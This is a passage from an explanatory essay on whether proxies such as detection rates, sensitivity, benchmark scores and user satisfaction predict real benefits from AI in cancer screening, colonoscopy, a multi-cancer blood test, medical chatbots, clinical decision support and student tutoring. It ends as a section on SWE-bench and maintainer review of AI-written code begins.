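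Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which often never spread. The lack of a rise for in-situ cancers is not good evidence against overdiagnosis, because they seldom cause symptoms and so few become interval cancers. Subtracting the invasive cases from all interval cancers leaves about 7 in the AI group and 4 in the standard-reading group. If, to use invented figures, screening found 50 in-situ cancers with standard reading and 75 with AI, detection would be half again as high with AI, but sensitivity would be slightly lower, at 91 percent (75 out of 82) compared with 93 percent (50 out of 54).

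Across the whole trial, AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, and the AI group then had about 11 fewer interval cancers, for a net difference of about 65 more diagnosed cancers. Some of these would have been diagnosed later without AI, and treating them earlier may help, but others may never have caused harm.

Later screening rounds could help separate these possibilities. If the additional tumours were growing, radiologists should find more cancers in the standard group than in the AI group at the next rounds, and the gap between the two totals should close. If the tumours were harmless and too faint for standard reading to pick up, the gap should remain. This test works only if radiologists use standard reading for both groups in those rounds. If they use AI for everyone, they will find the harmless tumours in the standard group too, and the gap will close either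 way.

Later screening rounds would also show whether women in the AI group have fewer large or advanced cancers. The number of these cancers would be better evidence of benefit than sensitivity, though it still wouldn't measure deaths. Lång has called for studies of those rounds. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, so even the non-inferiority result may not hold in other programmes.

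### Colonoscopy: more polyps, mostly small ones

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, benign polyps that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI tools draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual proxy for quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

There is extensive evidence that AI affects this proxy. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. In six smaller studies, AI cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35 to 16 percent.

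Most of the gain came from small growths, which seldom become cancer. Doctors worry most about advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. The average number of these found per colonoscopy rose from 0.12 to 0.13, but the confidence interval included no change. The share of patients with at least one advanced growth rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7 percent, when the count included advanced serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous polyp. So AI may find a few more of the dangerous growths, but fewer than the eight-point rise in the detection rate suggests.

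*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at four Taiwanese hospitals. It analysed 1,356 patients, most of whom had tested positive for blood in the stool. Doctors found an average of 1.41 adenomas per patient with AI and 1.20 without it. About three quarters of that difference came from adenomas of five millimetres or less. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient was almost the same, at 0.26 with AI and 0.24 without it.

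Two European trials in patients with positive stool tests had similar results, and neither found that AI increased the detection of advanced growths (Puig and Pellisé, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*). Doctors in such hospitals may already find nearly all the large growths. AI might help more where doctors miss more growths, and Hsu and colleagues found the clearest gain among less experienced doctors, whose detection rate was 58.0 percent with AI and 47.9 percent without it.

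### Why a good doctor's detection rate may not predict what AI will do

The detection rate became a standard measure of quality because higher rates were associated with fewer cancers later. Hsu and colleagues cite the usual figure that each additional percentage point is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer after the colonoscopy. By that rule, an increase of eight points should lower the risk by about 22 percent.

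That figure comes from comparing different doctors. A doctor who finds adenomas in 45 percent of patients probably differs in many ways from one who finds them in 37 percent. The first doctor may clean the bowel more thoroughly, look behind more folds, recognise flat growths and remove polyps completely. All of these habits could prevent cancer, and the detection rate goes up with them. Like frailty in the earlier example, the doctor's skill is a common cause of the proxy and the outcome.

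AI raises the detection rate without changing most of those habits. It can mark a polyp on the screen, but it can't show the doctor parts of the bowel the camera never reached, and it doesn't remove the polyp. A one-point increase in the detection rate from AI may therefore prevent less cancer than a one-point difference between two doctors. It could still prevent some, since a few small adenomas become cancers, perhaps more than ten years later. Measuring how much would require comparing later cancers in patients randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI.

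None of the 44 trials measured cancer or death. The panel behind a 2025 guideline in the *BMJ* therefore commissioned a simulation that follows 100,000 screened people aged 60 to 69 for ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues report the results.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
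| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding after the procedure | 19 | 20 | 1 more (interval includes no change) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented. The estimate of cancers prevented is less reliable than the estimate of extra follow-up, because the simulation took the link between detection rates and later cancer from an observational study that compared doctors. It therefore assumes that a one-point rise in the detection rate from AI prevents as many cancers as a one-point difference between doctors, and this assumption is in doubt. If the rise from AI prevents fewer, the benefit is smaller than the estimated 11 cancers.

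The rise in follow-up rests on fewer assumptions. Doctors schedule further colonoscopies according to the number, size and type of growths they find, so finding more adenomas leads to more appointments. How many more depends on the rules a country uses. In the Taiwanese trial, 10.4 percent of patients in the AI group and 7.2 percent in the other group qualified for a repeat colonoscopy in three to five years under US rules. Under European rules, nearly equal shares needed one in three years, 18.4 and 17.9 percent. A health system could therefore keep some of the possible benefit and avoid some of the burden by following up small adenomas less often.

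A trial large enough to replace the simulation would be very hard to run. By the standard formula, it would need about 98,000 patients in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. Detecting a fall from 15 to 13 deaths per 10,000 would take about 550,000 in each group. Puig and Pellisé hope that large studies of AI in routine use, such as ACCEPT, will show whether cancers and deaths decline. They also mention early evidence that doctors who get used to the AI find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

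### Three guidelines on much the same evidence

Three expert groups issued guidance in 2025 and reached different positions. The *BMJ* panel made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) made a weak recommendation in favour, after its panel voted 13 to 6.

The ESGE panel used the *BMJ* panel's evidence tables, so different data can't explain why the two panels disagreed. Both agreed that the evidence was weak and the likely benefit small. Bretthauer and colleagues print the two statements that the ESGE panel chose between, which differ in what they prioritise. In the statement against AI, avoiding likely burdens, such as repeat colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, matters more than an uncertain benefit. In the statement in favour, the chance of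 avoiding cancer and death matters more.

Each statement also includes a judgment about what most well-informed patients would want, for which the panels had almost no evidence. The *BMJ* panel looked for studies of patients' preferences about AI in colonoscopy, found no relevant ones and made its own best guess. The ESGE panel did the same and guessed differently. Its recommendation refers to people who have "already decided" to have a colonoscopy, and they may care more than others about avoiding cancer. Its members were also colonoscopy specialists, who may put a higher value on finding polyps. Members with a financial interest in AI products couldn't vote.

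The AGA gave weight to the strain on a health system that has to remove and follow up many low-risk polyps. A patient may reasonably ignore that strain, but a country with a waiting list can't, because each additional follow-up colonoscopy takes an appointment that someone with symptoms could have used.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute fairly cheaply with a survey that shows patients the numbers in the table, with their uncertainty, and asks whether they would want the AI. More trials that measure only the adenoma detection rate would do little to settle it, since all three groups already accept that AI finds more adenomas.

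### A blood test for many cancers: NHS-Galleri

Tumours shed DNA into the blood. This DNA carries chemical tags called methyl groups, in patterns that differ from those of healthy cells. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that GRAIL's Galleri test uses AI to classify the patterns because they are too complex to read by eye. The classifier reports either a cancer signal or no cancer signal, and predicts which organ a signal comes from.

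Researchers in the NHS-Galleri trial took blood from about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77, once a year for up to three years. They tested samples from half the participants and stored the rest. Anyone with a positive test went to hospital for investigation, and both groups kept their usual NHS screening. The main outcome was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses in 12 cancers that together cause about two thirds of cancer deaths. GRAIL paid for the trial, and the researchers first presented full results in May 2026.

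The test roughly quadrupled the number of cancers found through screening. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers of all types in the tested group and 290 in the other. But the tested group had only 7 percent more cancers in total, 3,637 against 3,400. Of the 883 additional cancers that screening found, doctors would have diagnosed about 646 during the trial anyway, usually because of symptoms. The other 237 would have surfaced later or not at all.

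This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in MASAI, where only about 11 of 76 additional detections replaced interval cancers. The comparison is rough because the two trials differ in length and in the cancers they cover, but it suggests that Galleri mostly finds cancers that are close to causing symptoms. That makes overdiagnosis less likely, but it also leaves less time for earlier treatment to help.

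The test also missed many cancers. In its announcement of the full results, GRAIL (2026) reported a sensitivity of 54.7 percent for the 12 chosen cancers and 30.7 percent for all cancers, counting those diagnosed within a year of each blood sample. Of 1,801 positive tests, 937 led to a cancer diagnosis.

### What happened to late-stage cancer

The researchers had hoped that stage III and IV diagnoses would fall by 20 percent, but the rate was 3 percent higher in the tested group (ratio 1.03, interval 0.92 to 1.14). The lower limit rules out a reduction of more than about 8 percent over the period of the trial, so a small sample does not explain the absence of the expected reduction.

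The company emphasizes stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs. These fell by 14 percent overall and by more in later rounds. For the 12 chosen cancers, the table gives the ratio of diagnoses in the tested group to diagnoses in the other group. Its last column comes from an invented example.

| | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV only | Invented test that only brings diagnoses forward |
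|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) | 1.20 |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) | 1.00 |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 0.94 |
| **All rounds** | **1.03 (0.92 to 1.14)** | **0.86 (0.74 to 1.00)** | **1.03** |

Harpal Kumar, GRAIL's chief scientific officer, gives two reasons for the rise in stage III cancers. The first is that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The second is that some cancers were already at stage III when the trial began, and the test found them before they caused symptoms, while similar cancers in the comparison group had not yet been diagnosed. Kumar expects the comparison group to catch up. GRAIL also argues that the second and third rounds better indicate what yearly screening would achieve, because the first round also finds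 cancers that had accumulated before screening began.

In the National Lung Screening Trial, which did save lives, late-stage cancers also declined only from the second round. But the same pattern could appear if the test prevented no late-stage cancer. Suppose that, without testing, 100 people in each group would be diagnosed with late-stage cancer each year, and that each of three yearly tests brings 20 of the next year's diagnoses forward without changing their stage. The tested group has 120 diagnoses in the first year. It has 100 in the second and third years, because the 20 diagnoses brought forward from the following year replace the 20 already made the year before. In the year after the last test, it has 80.

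Participants in NHS-Galleri had a median of 17 months of follow-up after their third test. The last column of the table counts all of that time as the third round. In every row for stages III and IV combined, its value falls within the trial's confidence interval. The example shows that the improvement from round to round is weak evidence that the test prevents late-stage cancer. It doesn't establish what happened in the trial, because it uses a figure chosen to match the first round.

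A further analysis with 12 more months of data, announced on the NHS-Galleri trial's website, will help. If the test only brought diagnoses forward, the overall ratio should settle at about 1.00. A ratio clearly below 1.00 would mean that some people avoided a late-stage diagnosis altogether.

### Is the fall in stage IV cancer a benefit?

The decline in stage IV diagnoses is the best evidence in Galleri's favour, and the invented test doesn't explain it. GRAIL calls the decline nominally significant, but Levin-Scherz, a physician who advises employers on health coverage, calls it non-significant. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.998, which the published paper, *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), rounds to 1.00.

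The word "nominally" matters because the trial made many comparisons. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), the researchers planned to test the 12 cancers first and move on to wider groups only if that result was significant. This sequence keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, but the first result was not significant, so the sequence stopped there. The stage IV comparison was also planned in advance, so it deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards, but less than a main result.

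If the decline is real, it helps patients only if a cancer that screening finds at stage III is easier to cure than it would have been at stage IV. GRAIL points to English survival figures, which show that 64.2 percent of patients with stage III colorectal cancer are alive after five years, compared with 11.0 percent at stage IV. For oesophageal cancer, the figures are 24.7 and 6.2 percent.

These figures come mostly from patients diagnosed without the blood test. Patients whose cancers the test detects may do worse than others at the same stage, and lead time inflates their survival after diagnosis. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, Nitzan Rosenfeld, who directs the Barts Cancer Institute in London, says a key shortcoming of this kind of outcome is that it is hard to separate cure from lead time. Rosenfeld still finds the trend across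 rounds exciting and thinks late-stage cancer might keep declining if screening went on for longer.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London is more critical. In the same collection of comments, he objects that GRAIL's announcement led with a secondary result after the main one had failed, and he calls the explanation for the stage III rise speculative. He had earlier warned, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings*, that more early-stage diagnoses can reflect overdiagnosis. Stage I and II diagnoses of the 12 cancers rose by 16 percent in the trial. Since late-stage diagnoses did not fall, the trial can't yet show how many of these early cancers would have become dangerous.

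The debate is now about whether doctors should use the test. An editorial published with the trial gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening, as Levin-Scherz reports. Anthony Letai, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, also says the data don't support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026).

Advisers to the FDA were more favourable. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a panel of ten voted unanimously that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. The vote doesn't bind the agency. The panel's question differed from the editorial's, because a regulator can approve a test for people who choose to have it without recommending it for everyone over 50. At least one member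 must have judged the benefits greater than the risks without voting that the test is effective, which is hard to defend unless "effective" means something stricter than "beneficial".

Screening may harm people who never took the test. Half of the positive results were false alarms, and each one used scans or biopsies that other patients were waiting for. A study of English regions by Mann and colleagues found that taking part in the trial was associated with modest delays in cancer diagnosis, according to epocrates. Comparing the trial's two groups can't reveal this harm, because both groups wait in the same hospital queues.

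The stored blood gives researchers an unusually good way to measure overdiagnosis. They plan to test the comparison group's first samples and count how many people who would have had a positive result develop cancer within three to four years. As in the lung screening trials, a lasting gap between the two groups would point to overdiagnosis. The registry also lists cancer deaths up to eight years after randomisation as an outcome, which means follow-up until 2030 for the last people to enrol.

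## Do high AI scores predict that people using the AI will do better?

The cancer screening trials followed people whose doctors used the AI. Claims that a chatbot helps people usually rest on a benchmark score, which measures how well the model alone answers questions that an expert has written out in full. Several studies published since 2025 have measured both a proxy like this and how well people did when they used the AI.

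### Members of the public with medical questions

The largest study of this kind with members of the public, led by Andrew Bean, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Nearly 1,300 people had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot and others their normal sources, such as a search engine. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* identifies the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024.

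When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified the condition in 95 percent of cases and the right next step in 56 percent. People using the same models identified the condition in about 34 percent of cases and the right next step in 44 percent. They did no better on either question than people without a chatbot.

The most often quoted comparison, 95 percent against 34, compares a model with a person, so it doesn't measure a treatment effect. A chatbot could be half as accurate when people use it and still help those who would have done very badly without it. The evidence that these chatbots didn't help comes from the comparison group.

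The choice of measure matters too. For someone who is ill, knowing whether to go to hospital is usually more important than knowing the name of the disease. On that question the gap was only 12 points, largely because the models themselves scored only 56 percent. That score was already a warning, which anyone who looked only at the 95 percent score for naming the disease would have missed.

The researchers found three problems in the conversations. People often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and people struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

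### How much did each problem contribute?

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to break down the gap between the models' score and that of the people in the trial. The models scored 95 percent on the doctors' descriptions but 83 percent on single messages written by patients, so they attribute 12 points of the gap to who wrote the query. In back-and-forth conversations, the score fell another 19 points, to 64 percent. The people in the trial scored 34 percent, a further drop of 30 points.

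Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. They argue that a better benchmark could account for the first 31 points by including patients' own words and longer conversations. They attribute the other 30 points to what people do with the answers, which a benchmark can't observe.

That conclusion depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that each step's contribution depends on the order, but they say the total for the first two steps does not. This is true only if both steps come before the users' decisions.

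Suppose that people identify the condition only when the chatbot does. In the trial they would then have taken up 34 of every 64 correct answers, or 53 percent. If they took up the same share of the answers to the doctors' descriptions, they would be right in 53 percent of 95 percent of cases, or about 50 percent. Starting with the users' decisions therefore gives a different split:

| Order of steps | Points lost to queries and conversation | Points lost to users' decisions |
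|---|---|---|
| Conversation first, as Raman and colleagues did it | 31 | 30 |
| Users' decisions first | 16 | 45 |

Both rows describe the same data. In this example, a chatbot that lost no accuracy in conversation would raise users from 34 to 50 percent, a gain of 16 points instead of 31, because they would still ignore or misread nearly half of its correct answers.

The 30 points are also a remainder, so they include every loss that nobody measured separately. Some people may have rejected a correct answer, picked the wrong condition from a list, or stopped reading early. A chatbot that gave shorter, clearer answers might prevent some of these losses, so it is too strong to say that no benchmark could capture them. Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration and warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

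### Would newer models do better?

No one seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. We would learn little from higher scores on the original benchmark, since 95 percent leaves almost no room for improvement. Some newer studies test parts of the problem.

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented patients whose first messages were vague. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient complained of vomiting, suspected food poisoning, and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which pointed to a dangerous complication. None of the three models began by asking this patient about long-term illness or medication.

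When given a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice, the models gave no early advice in any of the 12 runs, though only one model then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans that patients stated, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition and used no real patients, so their results don't show how often such replies cause harm. The results do suggest that one problem from the Oxford trial persisted in mid-2026, and that developers can partly fix it without a better model.

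Tests without users can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, how urgently patients needed care. They were right in 63.6 percent of cases when they had to follow a rigid answer format, and in 70.1 percent when the question and answer were in natural language.

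Google has run a randomised study with real users, but it measured their impressions instead of their health. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare to see a doctor. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. When surveyed immediately after their conversations, people who had used an agent were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. They may well have been better prepared, but a survey taken before the appointment can't show whether the appointment went better.

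### Health workers in Nigeria liked the advice

A study in Nigeria shows how far users' approval can differ from other measures. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on work at two clinics in Kano from January to May 2025. Twenty-one community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, commented on each plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

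The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and in 95 percent of cases they said the AI had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the AI in only 0.5 percent of cases, but they had to write an explanation each time they did. When they left the study, more than half said the AI sometimes made errors.

The physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans. The AI lowered that share by about 1 point, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary drugs slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

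The researchers also offered laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests, which let them check whether the AI directed tests to the right people.

| Condition | Change in tests after AI advice | Positive results among those tests |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 1 |
| Anaemia | 27 added | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 added | 1 |

Dropping the malaria tests was mostly an improvement, because malaria was rare in the dry season. The added tests were no better targeted than random ones. About 11 percent of the patients assessed for anaemia had it, and about 4 percent of those assessed for urinary infections had one, so 42 randomly chosen tests would have found three or four cases, while the tests added on the AI's advice found two. These numbers are too small to show that the AI did worse than chance.

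The workers did little to separate good advice from poor advice. The AI made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53 percent of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's own. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58 percent of those brought the plan closer. In the one case where a worker dropped a positive malaria test, the worker had misunderstood the AI. It had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

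Three academic doctors rated the AI as more helpful than the physicians did. They reviewed the written records of 59 patients, chosen because the physicians had seen large potential harms or large changes in the plans. The AI lowered the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points according to the academic doctors' ratings, but by only 4 points according to the physicians' ratings of the same patients, a drop that again could be due to chance. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have judged the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work.

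We can't tell from the study which group was right, or which of the conflicting proxies best predicts health, because nobody received treatment based on the workers' plans. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

### Better records in Kenya, but no clear change for patients

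Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has an AI tool that reads clinicians' notes and warns them about possible mistakes. In an early study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians reviewed records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians surveyed said the tool improved their care. Researchers later measured what happened to patients.

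*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that followed from April to July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

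Reviewers again preferred the records written with AI. The odds that they rated the record's content appropriate were 74 percent higher for the diagnosis and 71 percent higher for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group.

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the direction of the estimate reverses, and the AI group has 23 percent lower odds of failure (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). This is probably because the two groups of officers saw patients at a different mix of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients but 9 percent of the other group's, so differences between clinics could distort the raw rates. The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, and it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

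The trial doesn't contradict the earlier study. Suppose that every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and that the AI prevented 13 percent of those failures. The failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. It would need even more because each officer saw many patients. This trial had about 4,700 in each group.

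Care may still have improved less than the records did. The AI comments on the same notes that reviewers later read. If it prompts clinicians to write down reasoning they would have followed anyway, the record improves without any change in care. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with fever received suitable antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure.

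Clinicians also failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 percent fully and 57 percent in part, and the experts judged their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases. As in the Oxford study, assessing only the AI's answers would have overstated how much they helped.

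The 14-day outcome may miss some benefits. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the AI's help. A specialist confirmed the defect. If she is right, the child might benefit years later, and a count of treatment failures within two weeks would probably not include that benefit. But nobody can know what she would have done without the tool, and one success doesn't show how often the AI helps or misleads.

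The researchers did find one small practical benefit. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the AI cost 4 cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* used the proxy, clinician decisions, in its headline but also reported that patient outcomes had not changed significantly.

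### Students practised better and learned less

In the medical studies, the proxy improved and the outcome barely changed. A school experiment published in 2025, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, had a worse result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students one of two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. Students could use GPT Base without restriction, while GPT Tutor had safeguards, including guidance from teachers. Other students practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

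| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score, with AI | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with higher practice scores normally get higher exam scores because both reflect how well a student can solve problems. But AI can raise the practice score without the student solving anything. Suppose a student would have solved 10 of 20 practice problems alone, but with AI hands in 15 correct answers after working out only 8. The score rises by half, while the student gets a fifth less of the practice that leads to learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* gives a similar explanation for the GPT Base group, which relied on the software and didn't learn the underlying concepts well enough.

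This fits the surrogate paradox, since practice scores rose while exam scores fell. A school that judged GPT Base by practice scores would have adopted a tool that harmed its students. Practice scores did rank the two tutors correctly, since the one with the larger gain did less harm. But even a 127 percent gain in practice scores came with no detectable improvement on the exam, so a large practice gain did not reliably indicate more learning.

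*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking what someone can do with AI today for a lasting ability. It lists 28 cases in which AI systems scored well but proved less useful in practice, including six examples of temporal collapse. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected cases where scores and usefulness diverged, the list can't show how common the problem is.

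An exam without AI is easier to justify for school mathematics, where the purpose is for students to learn, than for a task whose only purpose is a finished product. For that kind of task, one could reasonably object that adults will usually have AI available. Bastani also argues that people need basic skills to use these tools well. If so, learning less now could also lower their later performance with AI, though the experiment didn't test this.

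### What can a benchmark score tell us?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their terms. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. *Predictive validity* is how well the score forecasts later performance. A medical exam could measure medical knowledge well without forecasting later performance with patients.

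One way to check construct validity is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). But scores on several medical exams could agree perfectly even if none of the exams involved a patient.

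*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Bean also led the Oxford trial.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
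| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Researchers disagree about nearly half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". The reviewers were generous about what counted as evidence, accepting, for example, an argument that a benchmark's design reflected what users want. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Newer benchmarks may be better, but a paper could meet every standard in the table without showing that higher scores lead to better results for users.

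To show that high AI scores predict better results for users, we would need evidence similar to trial-level surrogacy in medicine. AI systems with higher scores would have to bring larger gains to the people using them. The school experiment shows one reason this might fail. Both tutors used GPT-4, so the underlying model's benchmark scores were the same, but one tutor lowered exam results and the other did not because they used the model differently.

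*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, although ChatGPT-4 beats ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, and the test is weak because the studies also differed in their students and courses, and a real difference could have gone undetected. The review suggests that the coursework rarely needed more than the older model could do. If so, benchmark scores might matter until a model is good enough for the task and make little difference after that.

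### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks can still rule models out. If a chatbot can't identify a disease from a doctor's complete description, it is unlikely to do so from a patient's vague one. Raman and colleagues criticize benchmarks but call them necessary.

Benchmarks are also faster than trials. The Oxford and Penda results appeared in 2026 but concern models from 2024 and 2025. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. When a company releases a new model, no trial of its effect on patients can have finished, so people deciding whether to use it have to rely on benchmarks, older trials and judgement.

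In some studies, capable models helped their users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM. Students with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

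These users had medical training and worked from written material similar to a benchmark's. They didn't have to decide which symptoms to mention, so they avoided much of the loss seen in the Oxford conversations. Benchmark scores may therefore be a better guide when a trained person uses AI on a well-described problem. But neither study followed patients, and trained users can also be misled. When the LLM's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians accepted 77 percent of its correct recommendations instead of 34 percent, but they resisted only 35 percent of its wrong ones instead of 92 percent.

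Developers can also make benchmarks more like real use. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models questioned a simulated patient for up to 20 turns before making a diagnosis. On 60 difficult cases, they were right 27 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for resident physicians using the same interface. The paper proposes such tests as a cheaper step before studies with people. The tests could detect much of what goes wrong in conversation if the simulated patient is as vague and forgetful as a real one. They can't show whether a real patient would follow the advice. Raman and colleagues likewise propose testing in stages, from benchmarks to trials.

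No study appears to have tested directly whether benchmark scores predict how much users gain. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one of many models or to no AI, and plotting each model's effect on its users against its benchmark score, as statisticians do with past drug trials. The Oxford trial included only three models, too few to fit a reliable line.

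## Do more code and more discovered flaws mean better software?

Software is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured most of the steps between a benchmark score and a benefit to users. An AI system writes code that passes automated tests, a project maintainer accepts the code, the project releases a new version, and people use it. The target outcome is software that does more for its users or fails less often. The studies cover different steps, developers and AI models, so multiplying their figures together would not give a valid overall estimate.

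### From passing the tests to an accepted change

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it fixes the problem. In a real project, a developer proposes the change in a *pull request*, and a maintainer, who looks after the project, reviews it before merging it into the main code.

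In March 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. Nobody told them which changes were written by AI.

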